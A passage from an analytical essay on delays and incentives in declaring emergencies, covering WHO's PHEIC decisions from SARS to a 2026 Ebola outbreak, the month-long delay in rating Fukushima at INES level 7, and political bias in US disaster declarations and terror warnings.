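That result may have another explanation. The passenger from Liberia had carried Ebola to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, in late July, so other African governments had reason to be alarmed whatever WHO did. Emirates and British Airways suspended some flights to the region in the first days of August, before the declaration. Nigeria had only a handful of cases, so a model that tracks total cases would barely reflect the shock. With one outbreak and one declaration date, Worsnop can't fully separate the effect of the declaration from that of other events in the same few weeks.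 She found only one other week with an unusual number of new restrictions, the week of 12 October, just after a nurse in Texas caught the virus from a patient. This suggests that frightening news can have the same effect without a declaration.

The declaration probably brought some bans forward, but WHO may not have been able to prevent them by keeping quiet. If most of the bans would have come anyway once the virus reached a hospital in a rich country, waiting gave the affected countries a few more weeks of normal travel while the epidemic grew. C should include only the restrictions that a declaration adds. An official who counts every restriction will set the threshold probability too high and declare too late.

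About three-quarters of states imposed no restrictions. Those that did risked few consequences, because WHO did not use its power to name them publicly. Worsnop blames the restrictions on this lack of consequences. Every government benefits if others report outbreaks early, but when an outbreak occurs, some governments face pressure at home to close the border and almost no penalty for doing so.

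### A government's choice to report

WHO often learns of an outbreak from the government with the most to lose. In November 2002 health authorities in Guangdong, in southern China, told the national health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*). The disease was severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. Late that month an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people, including visitors from Toronto and Singapore. By May the disease had infected 7,000 people in 30 countries.

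Beijing's undercount of SARS cases in spring 2003 is better evidence of an incentive to downplay the outbreak than China's silence in the first months, which broke no international rule because SARS was not on the old list of notifiable diseases. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that the city's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government admitted. These patients were already in hospital, so finding them did not require a new test. The official count for Beijing then jumped from 37 to 339, and the health minister and the city's mayor lost their posts.

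Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, modelled a government's decision whether to report an outbreak as a signalling game, in which one party has private information and the others draw conclusions from its actions. The government has imperfect evidence of an outbreak. Reporting it may bring medical help but is also likely to bring trade restrictions. Silence may protect trade but makes a widespread epidemic more likely. Trading partners understand this, so a country's silence does not entirely reassure them.

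They find that some restrictions encourage reporting. Suppose that a report would cost a country 5 in lost trade and bring help worth 3, for a net cost of 2. If silence costs nothing, the government stays silent. But if nervous partners restrict trade with the whole region, including countries that have reported nothing, silence might cost 3 in lost trade, and reporting becomes cheaper at a net cost of 2.

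Better tests can have the opposite effect. A positive result from a more accurate test is more alarming, so trading partners may react more harshly. If the lost trade rises from 5 to 7, reporting has a net cost of 4 while silence costs 3, so the same government goes back to silence. In *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, published in Resources, Malani and Laxminarayan add that harsher sanctions also give governments less reason to look for outbreaks. If a ministry never runs the test, investigators won't find a suppressed result in its files later.

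Evidence from meningitis fits the model. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines what 54 African countries reported to WHO between 1966 and 2002. In 1988, new vaccination requirements for the hajj made a reputation for meningitis more damaging to a country. Reporting fell, especially among countries that had reported relatively few cases. After 1996, when a system for supplying vaccines gave countries something to gain from reporting, some that had previously reported no outbreaks began to report them. The paper concludes that such incentives probably matter more in the long run than help with surveillance.

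However, WHO's records count reports rather than infections. The vaccinations may have reduced the disease, and Africa had its worst meningitis epidemic on record in the mid-1990s, so part of each change in reports may reflect a real change in infections.

### Eastern Congo, COVID-19 and mpox

Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in August 2018. The Emergency Committee advised against declaring a PHEIC in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. By the June meeting, the virus had crossed into Uganda. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. The committee changed its advice after a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC on 17 July 2019, by which time more than 1,600 people had died.

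Aavitsland's reasoning resembled Briand's, but he gave it in public, where critics could answer it. The committee also had a better case against a declaration than WHO's officials did in 2014, because a large international response was already under way and health workers had an effective vaccine. A declaration might still have brought in money that the response badly needed.

The committee was split over whether to declare COVID-19 an emergency on 22 and 23 January 2020, and Tedros waited. By 30 January, 18 countries outside China had cases and the committee supported a declaration, which he made that day. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of the pandemic, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting.

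The panel was more troubled by how governments responded to the declaration. Most did not take urgent measures, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month. Many did restrict travel from China, against WHO's advice. A declaration can therefore lead to the restrictions that affected countries fear without the preparations it is meant to produce. Most governments' failure to act on the warning also weakens the case for blaming the pandemic on the week WHO lost.

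Tedros declared mpox a PHEIC on 23 July 2022, although the committee had advised against it in June and its members had opposed it by nine to six in July. It was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC without the committee's backing.

The affected African countries gained little from the 2022 mpox declaration. Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*, describes a later Independent Panel report on mpox. After the declaration, wealthy countries rolled out vaccines, but Congo, at the centre of the epidemic, had none. By 2023 cases there were rising and a new variant had appeared, yet WHO did not declare a second emergency until August 2024. A government that expects travel bans but no vaccines has little reason to want a declaration. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, argues that by the time WHO declares an emergency, it is already too late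 for many people.

### Declaring before the committee met

On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared a PHEIC over the outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola in Congo and Uganda, when Congo had only eight confirmed cases. In remarks that WHO (2026) published three days later, he noted that this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration.

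| Outbreak | Announced or reported to WHO | PHEIC declared | Days between | Deaths by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | Nearly 1,000 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | More than 1,600 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | About 170 |
| Mpox, first PHEIC | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | 5 |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | 80 suspected |

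The two days in the last row run from laboratory confirmation to the declaration. According to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), the agency had received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a health zone in north-eastern Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. The declaration still came only 12 days after that alert.

The virus had been spreading for far longer, and estimates of when it started kept moving earlier. WHO initially reported a four-week gap between the first known patient's symptoms and the laboratory result. On 20 May it thought the outbreak had begun about two months earlier, according to Reuters' *Ebola Likely Circulating in Congo for 2 Months* (2026). By August genetic sequencing pointed to February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was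 declared* (2026). Health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. Most of the time was therefore lost because the outbreak went undetected.

Other countries soon followed the American travel ban of 18 May. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) lists Jordan and Bahrain on 19 May and Canada on 26 May. KLM cancelled its flights to Uganda's main airport because other countries would not admit crews who had been there. In July the United States stopped even its own citizens from flying home from Congo until they had spent 21 days in a third country. The European Union refused to follow, saying there was no evidence for extra border measures.

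Reuters attributed these steps to WHO's declaration. This causal link is harder to establish than in 2014, because the outbreak had been public for only two days when Tedros declared the emergency.

Uganda faced travel restrictions even though it reported its Ebola cases openly. By mid-June it had 19 confirmed cases and two deaths, and New Vision's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026) described wide praise for its response. Tedros called the restrictions unnecessary given this openness, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026), but they stayed in place. South Sudan was also under the American, Canadian and Bahraini bans, although WHO's declaration had not listed it as affected. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, a country in that position has less to lose by reporting a case, because it already faces some of the restrictions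 that reporting would bring.

Governments harmed by travel bans may still impose them. Uganda's outbreak ended in August after 20 cases. Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026) reports that in October Uganda stopped people who had been in Congo from passing through the country, after two such travellers tested positive on reaching Kenya and Nigeria.

The quick declaration did not contain the outbreak in Congo. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths there by 17 November. This is weak support for Briand's view that declarations do little to control an epidemic, because the virus had a head start of about three months, there was no approved vaccine or treatment, and responders were working in a war zone. The toll might have been higher without the declaration.

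The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, which took effect in September 2025, probably do not explain the speed. Tedros acted under the second paragraph of Article 12, which in the 2005 text already allowed the Director-General to agree with the affected state that an emergency existed and then ask the committee only what to recommend. Earlier Directors-General had chosen to consult the committee first. The amendments may have helped indirectly by creating a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. Tedros could declare a PHEIC while telling governments that the outbreak did not reach that level, which may have made the declaration seem less drastic.

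Memories of 2014 may also have influenced Tedros, but the public record contains no direct evidence that they did. He said he moved quickly because urgent action was needed, and in its declaration WHO compared the outbreak with the 2018–19 epidemic in the same part of Congo, not with the one in West Africa. His own experience is a more likely influence. He had been criticized for waiting for the committee in both 2019 and 2020, and had overruled it in 2022. Hopes of reappointment can't explain the contrast with Chan, because both were in their second and final terms.

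The behavior of the affected governments is the clearest difference from 2014. In 2014, Chan's advisers feared that a declaration would look hostile, and Guinea was disputing WHO's figures. In 2026, Tedros consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda before declaring an emergency, and WHO publicly thanked both countries for their frankness about the risk. Their agreement removed the diplomatic reason for delay and let him use the part of Article 12 that doesn't require the committee to meet first.

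## The month it took to raise Fukushima's severity rating

The Japanese government declared a nuclear emergency on the evening of 11 March 2011, a few hours after a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Japan's nuclear regulator did not give the accident the highest severity rating until 12 April. Reluctance to declare an emergency can't explain why the rating took a month, because the government had already declared one.

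### How INES assigns a level

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped create INES, the 0-to-7 scale for rating nuclear events, in 1990, but each country rates its own accidents. In Japan, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) gave a provisional rating, and a committee of experts decided the official rating after investigators established the causes.

Under the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the edition in force at the time, raters judge an event on three criteria and use the highest result. Defence in depth, which concerns how many layers of protection failed, can give at most level 3. Damage to barriers inside the plant, such as melted fuel, can give at most level 5. Only the effect on people and the environment can give a 6 or 7, and those ratings depend on how much radioactive material escaped.

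Raters convert the release into terabecquerels (TBq) of iodine-131. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. One TBq of caesium-137 counts as 40 TBq of iodine-131 because it would give people a much larger dose. Noble gases count as practically nothing. The suggested boundaries are about 500 TBq between levels 4 and 5, 5,000 between levels 5 and 6, and 50,000 between levels 6 and 7.

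An accident can therefore reach level 5 while releasing hardly any radioactive material. The accident at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 is rated level 5 because much of the reactor core melted, although very little radioactive iodine escaped. A level 7 accident releases at least ten times the upper limit for level 5.

### From level 4 to level 7

Jeff Merrifield, a former US nuclear regulator who had become an industry executive, reviewed the early ratings a few weeks later in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (2011). He dates a level 4 rating for unit 1 to 13 March, though news agencies were reporting it on the 12th. On 14 March, after a second reactor building exploded, the French regulator argued for a rating of 5 or 6.

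On 18 March NISA rated units 1, 2 and 3 separately at level 5, and unit 4, where spent fuel had lost its cooling, at level 3. NISA's *INES Ratings on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS and Fukushima Dai-ni* (2011) lists scores for units 1 to 3 of 3 for defence in depth and 5 for damage to barriers. For people and the environment it lists "TBD" (to be determined), while noting that radioactive material was still leaking. Level 5 was the highest rating possible without an estimate of the release. It was therefore a minimum, though anyone who saw only the number would have taken it for an estimate of the accident's severity.

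On 12 April NISA replaced the three reactors' separate level 5 ratings with a single level 7. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, two estimates of the radioactive material released supported the change. NISA based its estimate on a computer analysis of the reactors by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a technical body that assisted it. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government panel, calculated its estimate from radiation measured in the environment.

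Later estimates were higher. *Discharge of Radioactive Materials to the Environment*, a chapter of Japan's June 2011 report to the IAEA, gives NISA's revised figures. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), gives its own in *Things you should know more about decommissioning*. The table converts these later figures with the same factor of 40.

| Estimate | Iodine-131 (TBq) | Caesium-137 (TBq) | Total as iodine-131 (TBq) | Multiple of the level 7 boundary |
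|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA, April 2011 | 130,000 | 6,100 | 370,000 | 7 |
| Nuclear Safety Commission, April 2011 | 150,000 | 12,000 | 630,000 | 13 |
| NISA, June 2011 | 160,000 | 15,000 | 760,000 | 15 |
| TEPCO, later estimate | 500,000 | 10,000 | 900,000 | 18 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 5,200,000 | 104 |

Most of this material had probably escaped before NISA settled on level 5. The June report identifies discharges from unit 1 on 12 March, unit 3 on 13 March, unit 2 on the night of 14 March, and units 2 and 3 again on 15 and 16 March. At 9 a.m. on 15 March, a monitoring point at the plant measured about 12 millisieverts an hour. At that rate, a person would have received in 100 minutes the dose that the government later treated as too much for a year. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) also puts the most serious release to the air at around 15 March,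 with a general decline afterwards.

### Signs of downplaying

On 12 March a NISA spokesman, Koichiro Nakamura, told reporters that the core of unit 1 might be melting. NISA soon replaced him, and his successors used vaguer language. TEPCO spoke of "core damage" until it acknowledged meltdowns in May.

TEPCO explained this only after years of pressure from Niigata, a prefecture where it hoped to restart another nuclear plant. In February 2016 the company admitted that its own manual had defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of the core. By 14 March 2011 it had told the authorities that it estimated the damage at between 25% and 55%. A panel of lawyers commissioned by TEPCO reported in June 2016 that Masataka Shimizu, the company's president during the accident, had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". During a televised press conference on 14 March, an employee had passed a vice-president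 a note with this instruction and whispered that it came from the prime minister's office.

The panel inferred that Shimizu believed the prime minister's office wanted the word "meltdown" avoided. But it did not interview Naoto Kan, then prime minister, or Yukio Edano, his chief spokesman, and both denied giving such an order. A later TEPCO president apologised in 2016 and accepted that the public would regard the episode as a cover-up. There is therefore strong evidence that the company suppressed the word, but only weak evidence that the government told it to.

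Officials also held back radiation forecasts. Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, for predicting where a radioactive plume would go. After the accident officials had no measurements of the release to enter, so they assumed one becquerel an hour. The resulting forecasts could show the plume's direction but not how dangerous it was. The government gave forecasts to the US military on 14 March but published none until 23 March, and most only in late April and May. In the meantime, thousands of people from the town of Namie fled to a district north-west of the plant, where the plume later passed. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, said in May that officials had feared a panic.

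The forecasts might not have been a good guide to evacuation. Japan's nuclear drills had relied on similar predictions, but a presentation published by NERIS (2012), a European network on nuclear emergencies, compared model results with measured contamination and illustrated how difficult it is to base protective action on such forecasts. The cabinet's inquiry panel thought officials should have used SPEEDI more, whereas parliament's panel thought it was too inaccurate to guide the first evacuations. Even so, knowing roughly which way the radiation was heading would have helped residents choose a road out of Namie.

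The government kept a worst-case scenario secret for longer. Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, to work out what would happen if workers had to abandon the site. Kondo's paper of 25 March 2011 described compulsory relocation as far as 170 km from the plant and voluntary departures as far as 250 km, an area that included Tokyo. The public learned of it only around the end of the year. Hosono defended the secrecy by saying that publication might have caused excessive worry and that people would have had time to leave.

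*Lessons From Fukushima* (Lukner and Sakaki, 2013) compares four investigations of the accident, set up by the cabinet, parliament, a private group and TEPCO. Parliament's commission (NAIIC, 2012) was the harshest on the ties between regulator and industry, calling the accident man-made and blaming collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator, NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and other important industries have similar arrangements with their regulators. *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis* describes how Japan's network of nuclear advocates, the "nuclear village", had made it taboo to question whether reactors were completely safe.

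These findings mainly concern the years before the tsunami. They suggest a plausible motive for NISA to play the accident down, but they aren't evidence that anyone there held back the rating to please TEPCO. A low INES rating also had little direct benefit for the company, because the scale triggers no fines or shutdowns. The main benefit was a few more weeks without comparisons to Chernobyl.

### What officials could not know

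Soon after the tsunami, the plant's batteries ran out and most of the instruments stopped working. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) later reconstructed the options open to a rater in the first days. The loss of cooling justified a 3 for defence in depth, but damage to barriers could have been anything from 0 to 5 and the release anything from 0 to 7, so nobody could honestly have given a more precise rating than "between 3 and 7".

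Experts have to infer the size of a release like this because no instrument measures it directly. They can work either from a model of what happened inside the reactor or from radioactive material collected outside. The Nuclear Safety Commission began using the second method on 16 March, largely by trial and error. It combined dust samples with SPEEDI simulations to estimate how much the plant was emitting when the sampled material escaped. It then ran SPEEDI again with this estimate and published its first map of doses on 23 March.

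NISA's method relied on TEPCO, the plant's operator, because JNES could model the reactors only with information from the plant. After TEPCO supplied fuller records in May, NISA's estimate of the total release roughly doubled. But TEPCO did not control all the evidence, because other people could measure the radioactive dust that had blown across Japan and overseas. By contrast, the records of an AI model's behaviour may exist only on the servers of the company that made it.

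The rating stayed at level 5 because NISA had left the release criterion blank, not because it had rated the reactors separately. IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) notes that the level 7 rating treated the accidents at units 1, 2 and 3 as one event, but at least one of those reactors would have exceeded the level 7 boundary on its own. NISA's total for the three was 370,000 TBq, so at least one must have released a third of that or more, about 123,000 TBq. For all three to stay within level 5, they could have released no more than about 15,000 TBq altogether.

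### Which days each explanation covers

The loss of instruments is enough to explain the low ratings until about 14 March. Even then, level 4 was probably too low for unit 1, because the IAEA now advises that a widespread failure to cool the fuel is more likely to warrant a 5. But the IAEA gives that advice with hindsight, and officials at the time were coping with explosions and a ruined coastline.

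Suppressing the word "meltdown" can explain at most four days of the delay. By 14 March the authorities had TEPCO's estimates of core damage, which pointed to level 5, and NISA gave that rating on 18 March. Melted fuel could not have raised the rating above level 5 without a large release of radioactive material. Kondo's worst-case scenario doesn't explain the delay either, because it described what might happen next and INES ratings are based on what has already happened. Both episodes are better evidence of a general reluctance to alarm people than of a decision about the rating.

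Between 18 and 23 March, NISA had no official release estimate, but it could have stated that the rating was a minimum. The manual already recommended a provisional rating based on the available information and expert judgement. NISA knew that three reactors had suffered core damage and were still leaking.

The 20 days after 23 March are harder to excuse. The commission needed some estimate of the release to calculate its dose map. Hirsch (2011) used release estimates from French and Austrian institutes to arrive at level 7 in *Fukushima*, an assessment for the environmental group Greenpeace dated 23 March. Officials had some reason to discount the view of Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power, but the institutes' figures were available to them too.

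When the rating rose, Seiji Shiroya, a member of the Nuclear Safety Commission, gave two reasons for the delay, The New York Times reported. He said the early computer estimates had large margins of error, and he suggested that an immediate level 7 rating could have caused a panic. He pointed out that some foreigners had fled Japan even though they faced little risk.

His first reason is legitimate but doesn't justify keeping the rating at 5. The true release would have been below level 7 only if NISA's April total was seven times too high, and within level 5 only if it was 74 times too high. If the March estimate was anywhere near the April ones, officials could have ruled out level 5 well before they could choose confidently between 6 and 7. In giving his second reason, he admitted that the expected public reaction affected what officials said. Shiroya's panel didn't set the rating, though,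 so his remark can't establish what NISA's own staff were thinking. Bureaucratic caution and fear of the public's reaction probably each explain part of these 20 days, but the available evidence doesn't show exactly how much.

### What harm the late rating did

Officials rightly based their evacuation and sheltering orders on the state of the reactors, without waiting for an INES rating. On the evening of 11 March, the government ordered people within 3 km of the plant to leave. It extended the order to 10 km and then 20 km the next day, and on 15 March it told those between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors.

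People in some places beyond 20 km did wait too long to be evacuated. Iitate, a village about 30 km north-west of the plant, was in the area of heaviest fallout, and on 30 March the IAEA reported that radiation there exceeded one of its criteria for evacuation. The Japanese government announced only on 11 April that Iitate and several other areas would have to evacuate over roughly the next month, because residents could otherwise receive more than 20 millisieverts within a year. The announcement came a day before the upgrade to level 7 and relied on measurements on the ground, so a higher rating in March might have increased the pressure to act but would not necessarily have led to an earlier announcement.

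The late rating mainly harmed people's understanding of the accident. For 25 days, anyone who looked up level 5 would have found Three Mile Island listed as comparable. Families outside the official zones who were deciding whether to leave, or what to feed their children, had a rating that made the release look far smaller than it was. Whether many of them relied on it is unknown. The rating then rose two levels while the plant was becoming more stable, which made the accident look as though it was getting worse.

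The late rating also gave the public another reason for distrust. Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster* (2012) reports that mistrust of the nuclear industry and its regulators remained high a year later, as the government considered restarting reactors. The private investigation faulted officials for failing to give accurate and adequate warnings. The late rating was one of several such failures, and probably did less damage than the withheld forecasts.

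### Chernobyl, and the IAEA's new advice

Much of the reaction to the upgrade concerned Chernobyl, until then the only level 7 accident. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs estimated the Fukushima release at about a tenth of Chernobyl's. Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributed the change to new data rather than to worse conditions at the plant. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) stressed that nothing had changed at the plant in recent days and that many people might misunderstand the news. The society also promised that no contaminated food would reach the market, but it emerged in July that shops had sold beef containing too much radioactive caesium.

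Merrifield thought the upgrade had come a week or two late, but also that level 7 might be too high. He pointed to Chernobyl's larger release, its wider spread and the Soviet authorities' slow evacuation. The rating was correct under the rules in force, since prompt evacuation does not reduce the amount released. His complaint is really about the scale's design, which sets no upper limit on level 7. If INES continued in the same tenfold steps, NISA's April estimate would still fall in level 7, and Chernobyl would fall in level 9.

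Denis Flory, who headed nuclear safety at the IAEA, conceded in 2012 that INES had not served its purpose as a communication tool during the accident (Dalton, 2012, *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*). The agency had previously only relayed what governments told it about accidents, but an action plan its members endorsed in September 2011 allowed it to analyse the information and assess possible consequences.

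For accidents that are still developing, the IAEA's 2014 guidance recommends that regulators with incomplete information publish a range or state that the event is "at least" a given level. It suggests that "at least level 5" might have been appropriate for Fukushima once it was clear that fuel had melted. It also advises regulators to add up the release from all the reactors on a site, agree in advance on who approves a rating, and explain whether a change reflects new events or better information. If NISA had taken these steps on 18 March, the public would have known that the rating could rise without the accident getting worse.

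The guidance also contains advice that could encourage delay. It warns that frequent rating changes may make officials seem to have lost control, which a nervous regulator could use to justify waiting. It also strongly recommends that other countries not offer their own ratings. This would prevent some confusion, but it would also have discouraged the French regulator from publicly disputing Japan's level 4 rating, as it did on 14 March.

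Japan's next regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, faced a similar problem in August 2013, when workers found that a tank at the plant had leaked contaminated water. It first rated the leak at level 1, then provisionally at level 3 on 21 August, two days after the first report, according to NucNet's *IAEA Document Reveals Concerns Over Fukushima Communications* (2013). The IAEA, in its *Draft of points for answer to the Permanent Mission of Japan*, suggested that Japan prepare to explain why it wanted to rate this leak when it had not rated similar ones. The regulator had raised its rating within days this time, but because it had not rated earlier leaks, the public had little to compare it to.

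## When declaring an emergency pays

Japan's nuclear regulator had little to gain from giving Fukushima a higher rating. Other officials can gain votes, public approval or extra powers by declaring an emergency, and these rewards would lead a self-interested official to declare at a lower probability of disaster. The best evidence comes from American disaster declarations, because presidents have made hundreds of them and researchers can compare them with the damage each disaster caused.

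### Disaster relief and elections

After a serious storm or flood, a state's governor can ask the president for a disaster declaration, which releases federal money for households and local governments. The law reserves this aid for disasters that the state can't handle alone, but the president decides which ones qualify and can refuse a request without explaining why.

Garrett and Sobel (2002), in *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, examined disaster declarations in all 50 states from 1991 to 1999. (The Federal Emergency Management Agency, or FEMA, distributes the relief.) They scored each state's electoral importance by multiplying its electoral votes by a weight, which was 1 if the two parties had won the state equally often since 1956 and 0 if one party had always won. A state with 20 electoral votes scored 20 if it was evenly split, but 12.8 if one party had won 80% of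 the time. They controlled for real damage using the number of events that insurers classed as catastrophes. A state that scored 20 points more than another received about one extra declaration every three years. States also averaged nearly one more declaration in 1996, when Bill Clinton was seeking re-election, than in 1991. Declarations did not clearly rise in 1992, when George H. W. Bush was running.

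Their most striking finding, that politics explains nearly half of disaster relief, concerns Congress's influence on payments after the president has declared a disaster, not the decision to declare one. Their model attributed 44.5% of relief spending to states having members on the House subcommittees that oversee FEMA.

In *Political Disaster*, Reeves studied the years 1981 to 2004 and measured each state's competitiveness by how close its previous three presidential elections had been. He controlled for the number and cost of insured catastrophes. From 1989 onward, a highly competitive state could expect 0.87 declarations a year, compared with 0.43 for an otherwise similar uncompetitive one. He found no such relationship before 1989. Congress had widened the president's discretion in November 1988, which may explain the change. But Ronald Reagan left office two months later, and his successors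 may simply have behaved differently.

Insurers' records are an imperfect guide to need, partly because standard American home insurance excludes floods. In 91 cases, a state received a declaration in a year when insurers recorded no catastrophe there, although dropping these cases did not change Reeves's results. The number of declarations also depends on how often governors request them. Garrett and Sobel had no data on requests, and Gasper and Reeves argue in *Governors as Opportunists* (2010) that governors exploit their state's electoral importance when requesting aid. If governors of swing states ask more often, those states will receive more declarations even from a president who treats every request alike.

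Reeves's result also depends on how he measured competitiveness. When he used only the latest election, he mostly found no effect. He infers that presidents respond to long-term trends, but the result could instead be fragile. Williamson (2017) concluded from different data that presidents don't consider electoral value when providing relief. Kriner and Reeves (2015), in *Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures*, found strong evidence that Barack Obama favoured both swing states and his party's core states in 2012.

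Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring the storm itself. Schneider and Kunze (2025), in *Disastrous Discretion*, studied every hurricane that struck the United States from 1965 to 2018. They found no political bias after very weak or very strong hurricanes, but areas governed by the president's party received up to twice as many declarations after medium-strength ones. They attribute about $400 million a year, or 8.3% of relief spending, to this bias.

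A small reward would produce this pattern, because it can change the decision in a borderline case but not when the damage is trivial or catastrophic. Reeves made a similar point in Harvard Magazine's *The Politics of Disaster*, calling actual need the best predictor of a declaration and saying that doubts arise in marginal cases. One marginal case was a 1994 freeze in Michigan that brought the state less than $6 million.

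Politics can affect the process before a request reaches the president. FEMA staff first help list the counties that may need aid. Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, compared these lists for 133 floods with estimates from a model of river flow. After an average flood, a county was 4 percentage points less likely to be on the list if the president's vote margin there was one standard deviation lower. The bias disappeared in the worst floods and seemed much smaller when a career civil servant oversaw the assessment. They studied only disasters that presidents went on to declare, so their results don't cover refused requests.

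These studies are better evidence of unequal treatment than of inflated declarations. If a swing state receives twice as many declarations as a safe one, the president may be too generous to the swing state, too strict with the safe one, or both.

President Trump's second term has renewed the complaint that presidents withhold declarations for political reasons. Lieb and Wildeman (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats*, that the gap in approval rates between states that had voted for him and states that hadn't was the widest since at least 1989. His approvals took a month and a half on average, also a record. According to *Disaster Declarations Continue to Highlight Trump's Partisan Favoritism*, a commentary from the left-leaning think tank CEPR, in October 2025 Trump reminded his followers that Alaska, Missouri and North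 Dakota had voted for him as he announced aid for them, and he refused aid to Illinois, Vermont and Maryland, which had voted against him.

A White House spokeswoman denied that politics played any part and said Trump reviewed requests more thoroughly than earlier presidents did. The approval rates don't account for how severe each disaster was. In his first term, Trump approved a larger share of requests from states that had opposed him than from those that had supported him.

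### What voters give in return

*Make It Rain?*, by Gasper and Reeves, estimates how declarations and refusals in the six months before an election affect votes for presidents and governors. It uses county election results from 1970 to 2006 and allows for weather damage and previous votes. The table gives the estimated change in the incumbent's vote share, in percentage points.

| | President or president's party | Governor |
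|---|---|---|
| President declares a disaster | +0.5 | +4.0 |
| President refuses the governor's request | −0.9 | +2.7 |

On these estimates, a governor gains by requesting a declaration even if the president refuses, while a president loses votes by refusing. Both therefore have a reason to treat a borderline storm as a disaster. Reeves estimates a larger effect for presidents, who gain roughly one to two points statewide from a single declaration in an election year.

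Voters' party loyalties also affect their reaction. *Natural Disasters, ‘Partisan Retrospection,’ and U.S. Presidential Elections* (Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020) studied Hurricane Sandy, which struck days before the 2012 election. In counties that had opposed Obama in 2008, he did worse where the storm had caused damage than where it hadn't. In counties that had supported him, the damage did not hurt him and may have helped. The study also found a similar split in Gasper and Reeves's data for 1972 to 2004. It mainly measured reactions to damage rather than to declarations, but if hostile voters blame a president whatever he does, he has less to gain by helping them.

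### Terror warnings and approval

A terrorism warning may raise public support for a president. In 2004 Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell University, compared terror warnings reported in The Washington Post between February 2001 and May 2004 with Gallup polls of George W. Bush's approval rating, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004). Across 26 warnings and 131 polls, approval rose by an average of 2.75 points in the week after a warning, according to The New York Sun's *Election Desk*. Willer couldn't establish how long the increase lasted. Approval of Bush's handling of the economy also rose, although the warnings weren't about the economy.

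The increase doesn't prove that officials issued warnings to help the president. Whitaker, in *Terrorism warnings as strategic appeals*, found that warnings were more common when Bush's approval was lower, and interpreted this as strategic timing. But approval that dips for a passing reason tends to recover anyway, so warnings issued during a dip may seem to raise approval more than they do. Surveys between late 2001 and mid-2004 found that warnings generally made people more worried about an attack but had no effect on presidential approval.

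An experiment avoids the problem of timing because the researchers choose who sees the warning. Willer and Adams (2008) surveyed 1,282 American adults for *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates*. About half read a news article in which officials warned that al-Qaeda was planning a massive attack. The article made them more concerned about homeland security but did not change their overall preference between John McCain and Barack Obama. Among political moderates, who made up 40% of the sample, it reduced support for McCain, who largely shared Bush's approach to terrorism.

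The reward may therefore depend on who is in office and whether voters still trust their policies. Obama's approval ratings didn't change after a man tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. In Vanderbilt University's *Terrorist threats unlikely to boost Obama's approval rating, VU professor finds* (2010), the political scientist Elizabeth Zechmeister suggests that his party's weaker reputation on national security cancelled out the advantage of being president.

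### The colour-coded alerts

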